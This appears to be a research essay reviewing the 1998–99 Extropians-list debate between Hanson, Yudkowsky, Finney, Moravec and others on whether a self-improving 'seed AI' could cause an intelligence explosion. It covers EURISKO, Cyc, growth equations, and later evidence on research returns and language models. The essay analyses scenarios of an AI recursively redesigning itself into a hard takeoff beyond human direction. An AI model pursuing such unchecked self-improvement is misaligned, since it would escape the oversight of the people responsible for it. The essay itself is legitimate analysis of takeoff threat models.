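The rise in IQ scores is awkward for this account. If Hanson was right that better thinking and teaching had caused it, then smart people had indirectly made later people smarter. But schooling doesn't change the basic design of the brain, and Yudkowsky could fairly say that this matters. When people can improve everything except one component, that component increasingly limits the result. The human record might therefore show diminishing returns because the brain stayed fixed, and a machine that could redesign all of itself might do better.

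Hanson also answered this on 24 September, pointing to the economic literature on growth, where many factors matter and growth doesn't suddenly explode because one that used to be fixed can now increase. Yudkowsky replied, "Intelligence is not a factor, it is the equation itself." This asserts the conclusion without arguing for it. Intelligence could affect every part of the process, and the problems could still get harder faster than intelligence increases.

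On 17 September Hanson had listed ten kinds of growth, including the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities, scientific progress and the record of particular learning programs, and asked Yudkowsky which were relevant comparisons. "None, of course," Yudkowsky replied. He rejected analogies in favour of a singularity as well as those against it. He said his theory was advanced enough to disprove other people's accounts but not to prove his own.

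Rejecting all ten analogies leaves Hanson without evidence about how quickly improvements get harder, but it gives Yudkowsky no evidence that they get harder slowly. The reason for expecting some increase in difficulty doesn't depend on an analogy. Anyone who can tell promising ideas from poor ones will try the promising ones first, whether they are working on a factory, a culture or their own source code. So the point about "C" and "C" weakens Hanson's evidence but doesn't refute his argument.

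### Lists of ideas

In the last week of September, under the heading "AI big wins", Yudkowsky told Hanson that on fixed hardware the gains from self-improvement would presumably add up to a finite amount. He called a small total a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough.

This narrowed the disagreement considerably. Yudkowsky was no longer defending endless growth on fixed hardware, if he ever had been. He accepted that returns eventually diminish, but thought they would do so only after the AI was intelligent enough to design nanotechnology. Hanson restated the model as three functions, which give the rates at which an AI can improve its computing power, optimisation and intelligence, given its current levels of all three. Yudkowsky (1998) accepted this in a message headed *AI big wins*, with one minor dispute over terms. Hanson still wanted to know why a breakthrough was plausible and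 not merely possible.

The answer depends on how the rate of improvement responds to intelligence. Hanson noted that growth is slower than exponential if the function for intelligence is concave, meaning that each extra unit of intelligence adds less to the rate of improvement than the one before, as happens to the engineer whose steps get 2 per cent harder. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he saw no realistic way to get steady progress from the model, only stagnation or jumps. He wrote that an AI can't apply the same optimisation trick over and over, any more than one can shrink all of Usenet, the old network of discussion groups, to a single byte by compressing it repeatedly. His argument is a good reason to doubt steady progress, but at least as good a reason to think that easy gains run out.

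On 25 September Hanson restated his objection without comparing AIs to people. He supposed that an AI has a list of ideas for optimising itself and some indication of which are most promising. Each idea either fails completely or makes the AI 10 per cent better, an assumption Hanson took from Yudkowsky. The AI evaluates the ideas and implements the ones that work. As it improves, it gets faster at implementing them, and perhaps at evaluating them too. But it sensibly starts with the ideas that are easiest to implement and most likely to work, so later it must evaluate more ideas to find one that works, and that one takes more effort to implement. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should then "get better faster than the problems get harder".

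Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the AI has to check ten ideas to find the first good one, twenty to find the second and forty to find the third. If it evaluates ideas 10 per cent faster after each success, the three searches take about 10, 18 and 33 units of time. Each good idea takes longer to find than the last, even though the AI is evaluating ideas faster.

Yudkowsky told Hanson, "Now *that's* the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" Hanson pointed out that he had made the same argument in his first comment on Vinge.

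Yudkowsky then conceded the central point for an AI at any single level of intelligence, where improvements come easily at first and get harder later. He thought the succession of levels mattered more, and compared it to a ladder whose climber's arms lengthen on every rung, by a lot at first and then by less and less. If the climber can't reach the next rung by the fourth try, the sixteenth will almost certainly fail too, and the climber hangs there until a human helps. Otherwise the climber goes all the way up.

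He used the same picture to explain why human progress looks so steady. He argued that a society has many ordinary minds and a few exceptional ones, so a genius eventually gets everybody past an obstacle, but each genius has a limited number of insights and passes their prime. An AI would be much closer to a single mind at a single level, though he admitted this wasn't strictly true. He asked Hanson to imagine that all the world's physicists had the same brainpower. They would not discover Newton's gravitation until all of them were as smart as Newton, and would then stay at that level until all of them were as smart as Einstein.

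This is a better reason to distrust the human record than the point about "C" and "C", because it explains how a record made of sudden steps could look smooth. However, it is a reason to expect uneven progress, which can take just as long as steady progress. The physicists could stay at Newton's level for centuries before the next step.

Hanson replied that the same problem arises when programmers choose between ideas for a new architecture, since they too try the best ones first. In another message headed "AI big wins", Yudkowsky (1998) explained that he meant the levels an AI pushes itself through, not the ones its programmers try. He argued that each jump in the AI's intelligence lets it come up with a new list of ideas, unless the jump is too small, in which case the AI has bottlenecked. He granted that each list probably behaved as Hanson described. He sent this message to Hanson alone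 by mistake, and the list saw it only on 1 October, three days after Hanson had answered it.

The idea of a new list addresses Hanson's argument, which the denial of analogies had not. It doesn't matter that the old list had become unrewarding if the AI can start afresh with easy ideas that it was previously too stupid to think of. Difficulty then rises through each list and drops at the start of the next. But the AI still has to get from one list to the next. Suppose a whole list makes the AI 20 per cent smarter. The AI continues if it needs to be 15 per cent smarter to think of the next list, but stops if it needs to be 25 per cent smarter. Hanson's question therefore applies again, to levels of intelligence instead of individual ideas, since the gaps between lists may grow faster than the AI's ability to cross them.

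Hanson answered on 28 September that many familiar growth processes also add new ideas and re-rank the old ones. Science is one example. He said this had rarely led to growth faster than exponential, and asked whether there were any arguments for expecting an AI to be different. The exchange seems to have stopped there. Hanson had shown that feedback and new ideas were not enough for an explosion, but his "rarely" allowed exceptions, and a machine rewriting its own design could conceivably be one.

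Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen commentators, thought it should be possible to model the process by making assumptions about how the difficulty of increasing intelligence depends on an entity's economic, informational and cognitive resources. He added the programmers' warning "Garbage In, Garbage Out". Fifteen years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) similarly proposed that people formalise their curves for the return on investment, so that each side could state which assumptions it thought history had refuted. He reviewed debates over how to interpret hominid evolution, Moore's law and the improvement of chess computers, which was the kind of evidence he had refused to consider when Hanson offered it in 1998.

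## A few large insights or many small ones

Hanson's lists of ideas left open how big each idea was. One missing idea about how to put a mind together might improve a machine greatly in a single step, whereas a million small facts and tricks could take a long time to collect. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in the September 1998 thread "Human AI to superhuman". Much of their evidence came from two programs by Douglas Lenat.

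### EURISKO and Cyc

Lenat's earlier program AM, from 1976, started with about a hundred elementary concepts from set theory and a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, for combining concepts and judging which results looked interesting. It rediscovered the natural numbers and the primes, but then its discoveries became dull, which Lenat put down to its heuristics being fixed. In his next program, EURISKO, heuristics were represented in the same way as concepts, so the program could alter them, try them out and keep the good ones. Lenat used it to design fleets for a science-fiction war game, Traveller, and won a national tournament with them in 1981 and again in 1982. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40. EURISKO was probably the closest example of a self-improving program that anyone on the list could cite.

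EURISKO slowed down too. It could not open up new subjects for itself, and it learned well only close to what it already knew. Lenat concluded that a program needs a great deal of ordinary knowledge before it can discover much. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project whose staff wrote common-sense facts and rules by hand in a formal language (for instance, that nobody can be in two places at once). He hoped that after about ten years Cyc would have enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself. In September 1998, after fourteen years, the staff were still entering knowledge by hand.

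### One short page

Yudkowsky opened the thread on 7 September with his answer to Max More. He was arguing from his own design document, which he had announced about an hour earlier as roughly half finished in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998). Hanson replied on 8 September that easy big wins are very rare and that growth comes mainly from many small improvements. He added that people who had tried to write AI programs had learned much the same.

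Yudkowsky told Hanson that the history of AI looked to him like "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He made an exception for fields such as voice recognition, where researchers had the right principles and were waiting for faster computers.

On 10 September Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky, who had just rejected arguments by analogy, was now arguing from the history of AI. Hanson argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, somebody should be able to write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was very far from the case, so he inferred that the field depended on many small insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate. He also thought Yudkowsky had missed the lesson EURISKO's creator drew from it, that researchers had already found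 most of the big wins and now had to collect small pieces of knowledge.

That evening Yudkowsky sent Hanson the page, more or less. He gave each of his big wins one sentence:

- HEARSAY II, a speech-understanding program: use many small procedures that read and change shared data, instead of a hierarchy of procedures with private data.
- David Marr's theory of vision: extract simple features from the pixels, and complex features from the simple ones.
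- Neural nets: catch a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly.
- Copycat, a program that makes analogies: build an analogy from small bonds and groups, and let high-level descriptions hold it together.
- EURISKO: heuristics that apply to any subject also apply to heuristics, and can improve them.

He compared these to general relativity, whose essential insight can be written in two sentences but takes years to understand. He thought it was still one big insight, in a science that also contains many small ones.

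The comparison does weaken Hanson's test, since an idea can be short on paper and still take an expert to use. But the years of study are what Hanson meant by accumulation. Somebody who knows only the two sentences can't calculate the orbit of Mercury. The speed of a takeoff depends much more on whether a machine could get through those years of study in an afternoon than on whether people call them "one big insight" or "many small ones".

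"Lenat's wrong," Yudkowsky wrote of Cyc, which he said had failed all its major goals and wasn't making much progress. He allowed that common-sense knowledge might be important, but said Lenat couldn't capture it in a semantic net, a web of labelled links between concepts. (By then Cyc relied mostly on formal logic, so "semantic net" was a loose description, but the objection to hand-written symbols still applies.) Yudkowsky concluded that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and failed with a lot of smaller ones.

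This argument infers a lot from two programs. Cyc's trouble might show that entering knowledge by hand is a bad way to gather it, and Yudkowsky partly conceded that the knowledge was needed. EURISKO is also a problem for his argument, because Lenat had seen his own big insight stop producing results. Later that month Yudkowsky cited AM and EURISKO to Hanson as programs that produce a spurt of ideas and then level off. He thought EURISKO lacked a design idea, while Lenat thought it lacked knowledge. A program that stalls for lack of either looks much the same, and nobody in 1998 had a way to tell which was missing.

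### Clark's question

When Yudkowsky granted Hanson on 11 September that a flaw in his version would probably count against the others, his example was "no big wins in intelligence". He may have conceded too much. The night before, another subscriber, John Clark, had told Hanson that the one-page test was a good point, and had then asked what happens if AI needs a billion small insights but the rate of discovery "increases astronomically". (He also asked whether anyone knew how Cyc was doing, since he hadn't heard much about it lately.)

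A hard takeoff doesn't need large insights if small ones come fast enough. A billion insights take about 32 years at one a second, but less than twelve days at a thousand a second.

Clark expected this because an AI's evolution would be entirely "Lamarckian", meaning that offspring inherit what their parents learned. People pass on culture this way, but not their genes. Clark thought an AI would change so fast because it could write anything it learned straight into its own design.

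Hanson answered the next day that he had been responding to Yudkowsky's idea of a few big wins, and that he would need to hear Clark's analysis of why insights should speed up so much. He wanted everyone to return to Vinge's idea for now and offered to discuss the others in a few weeks. He granted that the Lamarckian point was a reason to expect faster change, other things being equal, but wrote that the dispute was over how much faster and whether other things were equal.

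Hanson was right that Clark had asked "what if" without giving a reason to expect it. But Hanson also has to give a reason for his own expectation, because we can't work out how long insights take to find from their being small and numerous, any more than we can from "faster".

How long insights take depends on their source. An AI could find tricks for tidying its own code at the speed of its hardware, as Clark's scenario requires, but a lone system has to read, ask or look for facts about the world, which are mostly what Cyc's staff were collecting. If a design idea is missing, there may be no progress for decades until someone finds it and jumps ahead. Yudkowsky's view therefore makes a sudden takeoff more likely, but doesn't make it likely to come soon.

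### Finney's objection about tests

On the evening of 11 September, Hal Finney asked what each machine in the series was supposed to be better at. If the answer was only designing the next machine, he argued, the improvement would mean nothing. IQ tests might work at first, but the machines would outgrow them and have to write new ones themselves, and he wondered how anyone could judge an intelligence greater than their own.

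Yudkowsky replied the next day that a seed AI would redesign itself one module at a time, and that a module could be tested on something simple, such as speed, depth of search or the ability to beat Deep Blue at chess. He expected early AIs to be extreme specialists in programming that could retrace their steps if they reached a dead end.

Having a program keep whatever raises a module's score is a sensible way to build things, but it fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's because it accumulates small gains. A test of a single module is least likely to reward the change Yudkowsky thought most important, a new overall architecture. Simple scores can also go wrong, as they did in EURISKO, where one heuristic earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of other valuable discoveries.

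Finney also suggested that intelligence might just be a search through possible solutions. If each step offers ten choices, a machine needs ten times the computing power to look one step further ahead, so it would soon reach a limit. Yudkowsky answered that quantum computers should, in theory, handle exponential searches. This was too optimistic, because for a search with no structure to exploit, the best quantum method reduces the number of steps only to its square root. That doubles the depth a machine can reach, but the work still grows exponentially with depth. A good idea about where to look can save far more steps, which is a reason to care about large insights, and Yudkowsky would have done better to argue that.

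### How big the big wins were

In his evening message of the 10th, Yudkowsky had also quoted a news item about a biologist named Orr, whose model of adaptation involves a few major mutations and a rapidly growing number of minor ones. Yudkowsky took this as support for progress by leaps. Hanson looked at the paper's assumptions and explained, in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted back to him on 23 September, that the model describes a population climbing towards a peak that has suddenly moved and then stays still. The first moves are large and later ones get smaller, but this pattern disappears if the peak keeps drifting about as fast as the population climbs. Hanson also asked "over how many orders of magnitude" the genes that do fit the pattern fit it.

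Hanson saw that the size of a "big" win matters, because one only ten times the size of a typical win would hardly count as a leap.

Hanson thought the same model fitted AI, where the big ideas had come early and hardware was the main thing still changing. He granted that some big wins had to wait until computers were powerful enough to test them, and that these kept appearing fairly steadily. But he thought none was large enough to make AI programs ten times as productive on average. He added that Yudkowsky seemed to expect big wins because of his own great, largely untested designs, and that this was stereotypical of young people new to AI.

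Yudkowsky, who had turned nineteen that month, protested that he didn't fit the stereotype of a youngster with one great paradigm, because he had whole toolboxes. Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, replied that lots of cocky youngsters have full toolboxes, and compared them to gunslingers who get killed before winter however many guns they own. The better complaint was that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's designs, since his age proves nothing about them.

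Hanson's selection of posts by Finney and colleagues ends with one in which Mitchell Porter announced that he had listed the possibilities and flipped a coin, and could now confirm that a "big win" was waiting for the first uploads or human-level AIs.

### What became of the programs, and what came instead

Lenat dropped EURISKO for Cyc and never released its code. A copy turned up in a public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory after he died in 2023. Cyc lasted much longer, and Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold it to businesses and government agencies. Cycorp's staff eventually entered tens of millions of facts and rules, but Cyc never became able to learn the rest by reading. Hanson remained fond of Cyc, and his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky includes his essay "I Heart Cyc".

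Yudkowsky's low opinion of Cyc has therefore held up well, but his low opinion of small pieces of knowledge has not. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in enormous bodies of text. They learn that a person can't be in two places at once, along with a vast number of other things, because it helps with the predictions, and nobody has to type it in.

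The design of later neural nets supports Yudkowsky, since a programmer can write a small working version in a few hundred lines and the central idea is close to his sentence about neural nets. But he did not foresee it. About two minutes after sending Hanson that sentence, he told another subscriber, Emmanuel Charpentier, in the same thread that neural nets had not solved the problem of association. That was a fair comment on the nets of 1998. The later ones needed some new ideas and a huge increase in computing power and text, so they are a good example of Hanson's big wins that have to wait for hardware.

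The importance of content in language models supports Hanson's view. The same short program is far less capable when trained on only a small amount of text. As developers add text and computing power, prediction errors shrink roughly as a power law, the pattern he had pointed to in factory workers. But his guess that no single improvement waiting to be found would bring a tenfold gain now looks much too cautious, at least for language. The programs that finally absorbed common sense also did so without Lenat's method of writing it down rule by rule.

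Clark's question has also been partly tested. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than 200,000 years to read ten trillion words, and developers now put that much text through a model in months. The rate of collecting small pieces did increase astronomically. Progress was rapid, but it took place over several years, with people planning each round of training, and no model became vastly superhuman in days. This doesn't settle the question, because the models mostly weren't redesigning themselves. They also started with text that people had taken centuries to write, and a model that has read all of it can't get the same gain by reading it again.

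A machine may be able to produce some of its own learning material. DeepSeek-R1, a model released by a Chinese company in January 2025, improved at mathematics and programming largely by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer could check. In such subjects a machine can produce and test small lessons at its own speed, much as Clark imagined. Most of what Cyc's staff typed in could not be checked this way, and a machine has it only because somebody wrote it down.

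## What growth equations showed and what they assumed

If machines can make discoveries at their own speed, faster machines should mean faster progress. Vinge had assumed something like this. Hanson wanted to know how much faster progress would be, and over the next fourteen months several people on the Extropians list tried to answer his question with equations.

### Processor speed and the rate of progress

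On 7 September 1998, Hanson paraphrased Vinge as tying progress to processor speed, and proposed measuring progress by growth in world output. He argued that faster processors had hardly sped up this growth over the past century. He added that progress had sped up greatly over about a hundred thousand years before that, while the only processors, human brains, ran at the same speed. Even if the paraphrase were true, Hanson wrote, somebody would still have to say how much progress speeds up for a given increase in processor speed.

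Finney replied that evening that Vinge probably meant something less simple. Computers can run larger and more detailed simulations than any mind can hold, and this ability might start to matter only above some threshold. The world's computers might have made little visible difference so far because their total power was still tiny compared with that of all human brains. On current trends, they would account for most of the combined total within a few decades. If programs then had problem-solving methods about as good as people's, problem-solving ability might grow a millionfold or a billionfold.

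Hanson calculated that if total computing power drives the economy, and keeps growing at its present rate even once computers dominate, the economy doubles about every two years. He wasn't sure that was fast enough to count as Vinge's scenario. It would still be extraordinary, since he put the current doubling time at about 15 years. But his calculation held the growth rate of computing power fixed, and people who expected an explosion thought this rate would itself rise.

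### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky's essay "Staring Into the Singularity" gave a simple argument for why computer speed would rise ever faster. It starts from the premise that researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Once the researchers are computers, the next doubling still takes two years of their own time, but they think twice as fast, so only one year passes outside. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the infinite series adds up to four years.

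He had posted a version of this to the list by November 1996. Hanson replied that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that somebody needed to show why power should double every two *subjective* years. On 18 September 1998, Hanson called the essay the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and criticised it in more detail.

Hanson couldn't tell whose thinking was supposed to determine how fast computers improved. If it was all of humanity's, computers should have been improving for as long as the population had been growing, and they hadn't. The population had also tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computer hardware. If only hardware researchers counted, the doubling time should have shortened in proportion to their number. Hanson believed it hadn't, and asked whether anyone had figures. He didn't expect that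 doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time, or that large numbers of them could have achieved much in 1700.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that the passage was an illustration, "not a technical argument". He agreed that the literal scenario was implausible, since nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He defended it as a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computers and any improvement in the quality of thought. But these omissions don't make the scenario a least case if each doubling takes more thought than the last, because it then overstates the speed.

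Damien Sullivan objected to a different claim, that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced Moore's law. Yudkowsky had made this claim, but Sullivan argued that engineers lay out and simulate each new chip on computers built from the previous ones. Paper had already taken over some of the remembering and computers much of the evaluation of designs, which left people free to come up with ideas. The next step was for computers to come up with ideas too, but Sullivan didn't see why the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

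In October 1999, Finney explained the difference between exponential growth and a singularity. If x is the level of technology and it improves at a rate proportional to itself, then dx/dt = x. This is positive feedback, but it produces exponential growth with a constant doubling time, which he said people were used to. For a singularity, the rate has to rise faster than the level does, as in dx/dt = x². Each doubling of x then halves the time to the next one, as in Yudkowsky's story. Finney suggested this could happen if more people solve problems faster, because productivity would then rise with population, and output, which is productivity times population, would rise with the square of population.

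Sullivan was right that a feedback loop isn't enough to produce an explosion. Yudkowsky got one by assuming that every doubling takes the same amount of thought.

### Hanson's model of investment

Hanson had written his own growth equations before the discussion began. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what it would take for the whole economy to grow as fast as computing power. He treated growth as a market for investment, in which technology determines which projects are possible and what they would pay, and human impatience determines how much people will invest.

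People discount the future by about 3 per cent a year, and they want a further reward for waiting if they expect to be richer later. In what Hanson called the slow growth mode, better technology mainly leads people to save a larger share of their income, and the return on investment stays near the level they require for waiting. In the fast mode, people already save about as much as they can, so better technology raises the return, and growth can become very rapid.

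His equations combine, for people with ordinary attitudes to risk, into one expression for total growth:

growth = (p − n) × x / (1 − x)

Here p is the discount rate, n is the population growth rate, and x is the share of capital devoted to making more capital, divided by the fraction of the benefits that investors keep. (Hanson's appendix labels the equivalent formula as growth per person, but his figures for 1995 fit it only as total growth.) For 1995 he put p at 3 per cent, n at 1.4 per cent and x at 68 per cent, which gives growth of 3.4 per cent a year. If x rose to 90 per cent with the other figures unchanged, growth would be about 14 per cent a year. At 99 per cent, it would be about 158 per cent.

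Hanson estimated that x was 34 per cent in 1825 and 50 per cent in 1905, a rise of about a fifth of a percentage point a year. At that pace it would get close to 100 per cent around 2150, so he estimated that the fast mode might begin in roughly a century and a half.

He thought a single invention was unlikely to bring it forward by much. A technology raises the market return only if it improves the worst project that anybody still finds worth funding, so it has to improve nearly every kind of capital. Making a few projects spectacularly profitable doesn't raise the return, because investors use up the extra profit racing to be first. Microsoft's operating system gave the company many attractive investments, but only after an open contest in which its competitors tried harder because they could foresee that prize.

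In a comment published with the paper, Bostrom pointed out that the 2150 date rested on three data points, excluding the 1750 figure that Hanson himself called very crude. Hanson didn't dispute this, but said he had offered the extrapolation mainly to show where the economy had been within his model. Bostrom also thought superintelligence and nanotechnology together would be broad enough to meet the paper's conditions. Hanson agreed that both could apply very widely, but doubted that the first advances in either would lead to later ones as quickly as Bostrom expected.

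The supply of good projects is an input to Hanson's equations, which don't determine how quickly machine researchers could add to it. The model therefore doesn't settle the argument about whether AI improvements get harder to find.

Hanson soon arrived at an earlier date. On 11 September 1998, in the middle of the Vinge discussion, he finished the first version of a paper that described economic history as a sequence of exponential modes, each much faster than the one before. In the abstract, on his page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, he wrote that the economy might switch within about 50 years to a mode with a doubling time of between a month and four years. When he revised the paper, he told the list in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000) that he was basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century.

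Finney wanted to extrapolate further, through faster and faster modes until the doubling time shrank to zero. Hanson replied that after roughly four modes it was probably safe to project one or two more, but presumptuous to project dozens. In October 2004 a subscriber to the successor list, in a message headed *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, reasonably wondered how Hanson reconciled the new forecast with his earlier doubt that any single technology could speed up the economy so much. The investment model proposes a mechanism but has hardly any data behind it. The growth modes draw on a much longer record, but they don't identify the next technology, and four modes give only three transitions, as few data points as Bostrom had complained about.

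### Moravec's equations

In February 1999, Moravec put computers directly into the equations. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed and memory of computers. He assumed that equal additions to knowledge multiply computing power by equal factors, which he wrote as V = exp(W), in units that avoid constants. The result depends on who does the research.

If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, so that dW/dt = 1, then W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law.

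Now suppose that computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed. Then dW/dt = V = exp(W), or exp(−W) dW = dt. Integrating both sides, with t = 0 chosen so that the constant disappears, gives exp(−W) = −t, so V = exp(W) = −1/t. Time runs from negative values up towards zero. Computing power is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1, and infinite at t = 0. This is Yudkowsky's series of shrinking doublings in continuous form. It is also Finney's formula, because V grows at the rate V².

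Moravec thought it most realistic that people would keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtook them. He wrote this as dW/dt = 1 + V, whose solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). Computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, which happens at t = −0.69, and under the old Moore's law computing power doubles in 0.69 units of time. So V goes from parity to infinity in exactly one old doubling time, or eighteen months on Yudkowsky's figure.

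Moravec immediately doubted his starting assumption, which he called "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent inventions, such as a faster sorting method, a simpler processor design and a better kind of circuit, which multiply each other's benefits. But much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing stock of it may take more and more computation. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. Replacing exp(W) with exp(√W) still produced a singularity, but V = W produced only ordinary exponential growth. He also tried V = W², supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. This again produced a singularity, since the solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2.

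He couldn't solve the cases between V = W and V = W² at the time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a form that covers them:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at the start

The solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. With an exponent of 2, n is 1 and x becomes infinite at t = 1, while an exponent of 1.01 makes n equal to 100 and delays this until t = 100. Any exponent above 1 eventually produces a singularity. He also found equations that grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity, such as dx/dt = x(1 + log x).

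It may seem from this that everything depends on whether the exponent is a hair above 1. For the speed of a takeoff, that hair hardly matters:

| Exponent | Level at t = 5 | Level at t = 50 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 132 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | never |
| 1 | 148 | about 5 × 10²¹ | never |
| 1.01 | 169 | about 10³⁰ | t = 100 |

The three curves are barely distinguishable at t = 5, and by t = 50 all of them have probably reached some physical limit that the equations leave out. All three describe a hard takeoff if a unit of time is a week, and none does if it is a decade. A finite-time singularity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a hard takeoff, although much of the discussion treated the two as the same thing. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg points out that theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take as a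 sign that the theory has stopped applying.

### Diminishing returns and fifty years of economics

On 19 November 1999 Finney told the list about Moravec's page and quoted the version with V = W². He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He thought returns would diminish, and people would lose more and more to "friction" as they tried to coordinate a growing number of computers.

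Billy Brown, another subscriber, answered that diminishing returns wouldn't arrive "anytime soon". He thought making computers faster was less like making aeroplanes faster than like improving factory efficiency, because engineers have so many ways around each physical obstacle. He also saw coordination getting easier as software replaced inefficient dealings between people.

Finney's objection is easy to test in Moravec's equations, although neither of them quantified it. Let dW/dt = V^a, where V is computing power and dW/dt is the rate of discovery. If a is below 1, doubling the computing power less than doubles the rate of discovery. If a is 1/2, for instance, doubling the rate takes four times the computing power. Friction can also lower a.

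With Moravec's original assumption, V = exp(W), the equation becomes dW/dt = exp(aW). W still reaches infinity for any a above zero, at t = 1/a if V starts at 1. If Moore's law had been doubling computing power every eighteen months, lowering a from 1 to 0.1 would delay the singularity from about two years to about 22. Finney's diminishing returns can't prevent the singularity, however severe they are.

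With V = W^b, the equation becomes dW/dt = W^(ab), and W reaches infinity only if ab is greater than 1. Finney was right that diminishing returns could prevent the singularity in that equation, but they would have to be fairly strong. In the version he quoted, b is 2, so a would have to be a half or less.

Hanson joined in on 22 November. He saw a "more serious problem" in that people who wrote down such equations were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. He argued that anyone can produce equations with or without singularities, and that the best clues to which are right come from the equations that have best explained the growth of the past few thousand years.

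In Hanson's example of the usual approach, the growth rate of output is the product of several factors, such as physical capital, population, technology and skills, each raised to a power below 1. Increasing any one factor brings diminishing returns, but if the powers add up to more than 1, increasing all the factors together brings increasing returns. Suppose three factors can grow, each with a power of 0.3. The total is 0.9, and growth is slower than exponential. If a previously fixed fourth factor with a power of 0.2 can now grow too, the total becomes 1.1, and growth explodes. Hanson wrote that the key question was whether a newly changing factor is enough to "tip the balance".

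This was a more generous position than he had taken against Yudkowsky in September 1998, since his own equation implied that freeing one fixed factor would sometimes make growth explode. An AI that can do researchers' work is an obvious candidate for freeing such a factor, because it would let people manufacture labour that previously required raising and educating a person.

Hanson sensibly advised starting from successful equations, but economists didn't choose theirs only for how well they fit the data. Sandberg notes that economists who publish growth models usually seem to avoid explosive growth because they consider it unrealistic, and they choose equations for knowledge that rule it out. A model built this way can't count as evidence that explosive growth doesn't happen.

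One exception was a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. In it, larger populations produce more new technology and better technology supports larger populations, so population grows at a rate proportional to its square. Finney suggested much the same formula to the list. Kremer found that his model matched most of human history, although world population stopped following such curves around 1970.

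An even closer precedent was a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which Sandberg also describes. Solomonoff assumed that money buys machines as capable as computer scientists, and that computing power per dollar doubles faster as the combined community of scientists and machines grows. If the doubling time starts at four years, and spending at first buys enough machines each year to equal the whole human community, the equations reach infinity in four to five years. With a hundredth of the spending, they take about 21 years. Hanson couldn't find a published analysis of this kind in September 1998, though Solomonoff's had been in print for thirteen years. However, Solomonoff simply assumed that improving computers never gets harder.

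Davidson (2021) later did the exercise that Hanson recommended. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, he used standard growth theory to ask whether world output might grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. On his account, growth accelerated over the past 10,000 years because rising output increased labour, capital and technology together. It stopped accelerating when richer people began having fewer children. AI that could replace workers would make labour grow with output again.

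### The figures Hanson asked for

Bloom, Jones and colleagues properly answered Hanson's request for numbers on research effort and Moore's law two decades later. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the work, reported that each researcher's contribution to Moore's law had been falling by about 6.8 per cent a year. The doubling time had stayed at around two years. If it had shortened in proportion to the research effort, it would have fallen to about six weeks.

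Hanson had guessed correctly, and the figures are evidence against both Yudkowsky's illustration and V = exp(W). In both, a given amount of research always multiplies computing power by the same factor, so a much larger research effort should have made Moore's law faster, unless the extra researchers contributed nothing. Moravec's assumption of a constant number of people working at a steady pace wasn't realistic either.

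The same figures also fit V = W^b quite well, however, and under that equation they point towards an explosion. At 6.8 per cent a year, research effort takes about 42 years to grow 18-fold, which is a little more than four doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. If growth is steady, this ratio is the product of a and b, which has to be greater than 1 for a singularity. Ideas had become harder to find, but chips had improved far faster than the difficulty of improving them had grown. If chips did all the research, so that research effort doubled whenever chip density did, progress would accelerate.

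How quickly it would do so depends on a itself as well as on the product. Suppose machines take over chip research when the doubling time is two years. If a is 1, computing power doubles in about eighteen months and is ten times its starting level after three years. The equation reaches infinity less than seven months later. If a is 0.4, reaching infinity takes about nine years in all.

These figures are very rough because they treat chip research as only thought, when engineers also need laboratories and factories. Sullivan's point about design software also applies. If the engineers' computers are given a fifth of the weight in the research effort, that effort grew faster than the number of researchers did, and the ratio drops from five to just under three, which would still be enough for an explosion.

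Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to rewrite its software on the same hardware, and the margin looks much thinner for software. Economists call the ratio r, the returns to research effort. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, uses an r of about 1.25, which means each doubling of effort would bring one and a quarter doublings of efficiency. The figure comes from 2024 work by Erdil and colleagues on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls that work the most detailed of its kind, but adds that the estimates for several fields exceed 1 by a margin that isn't statistically significant.

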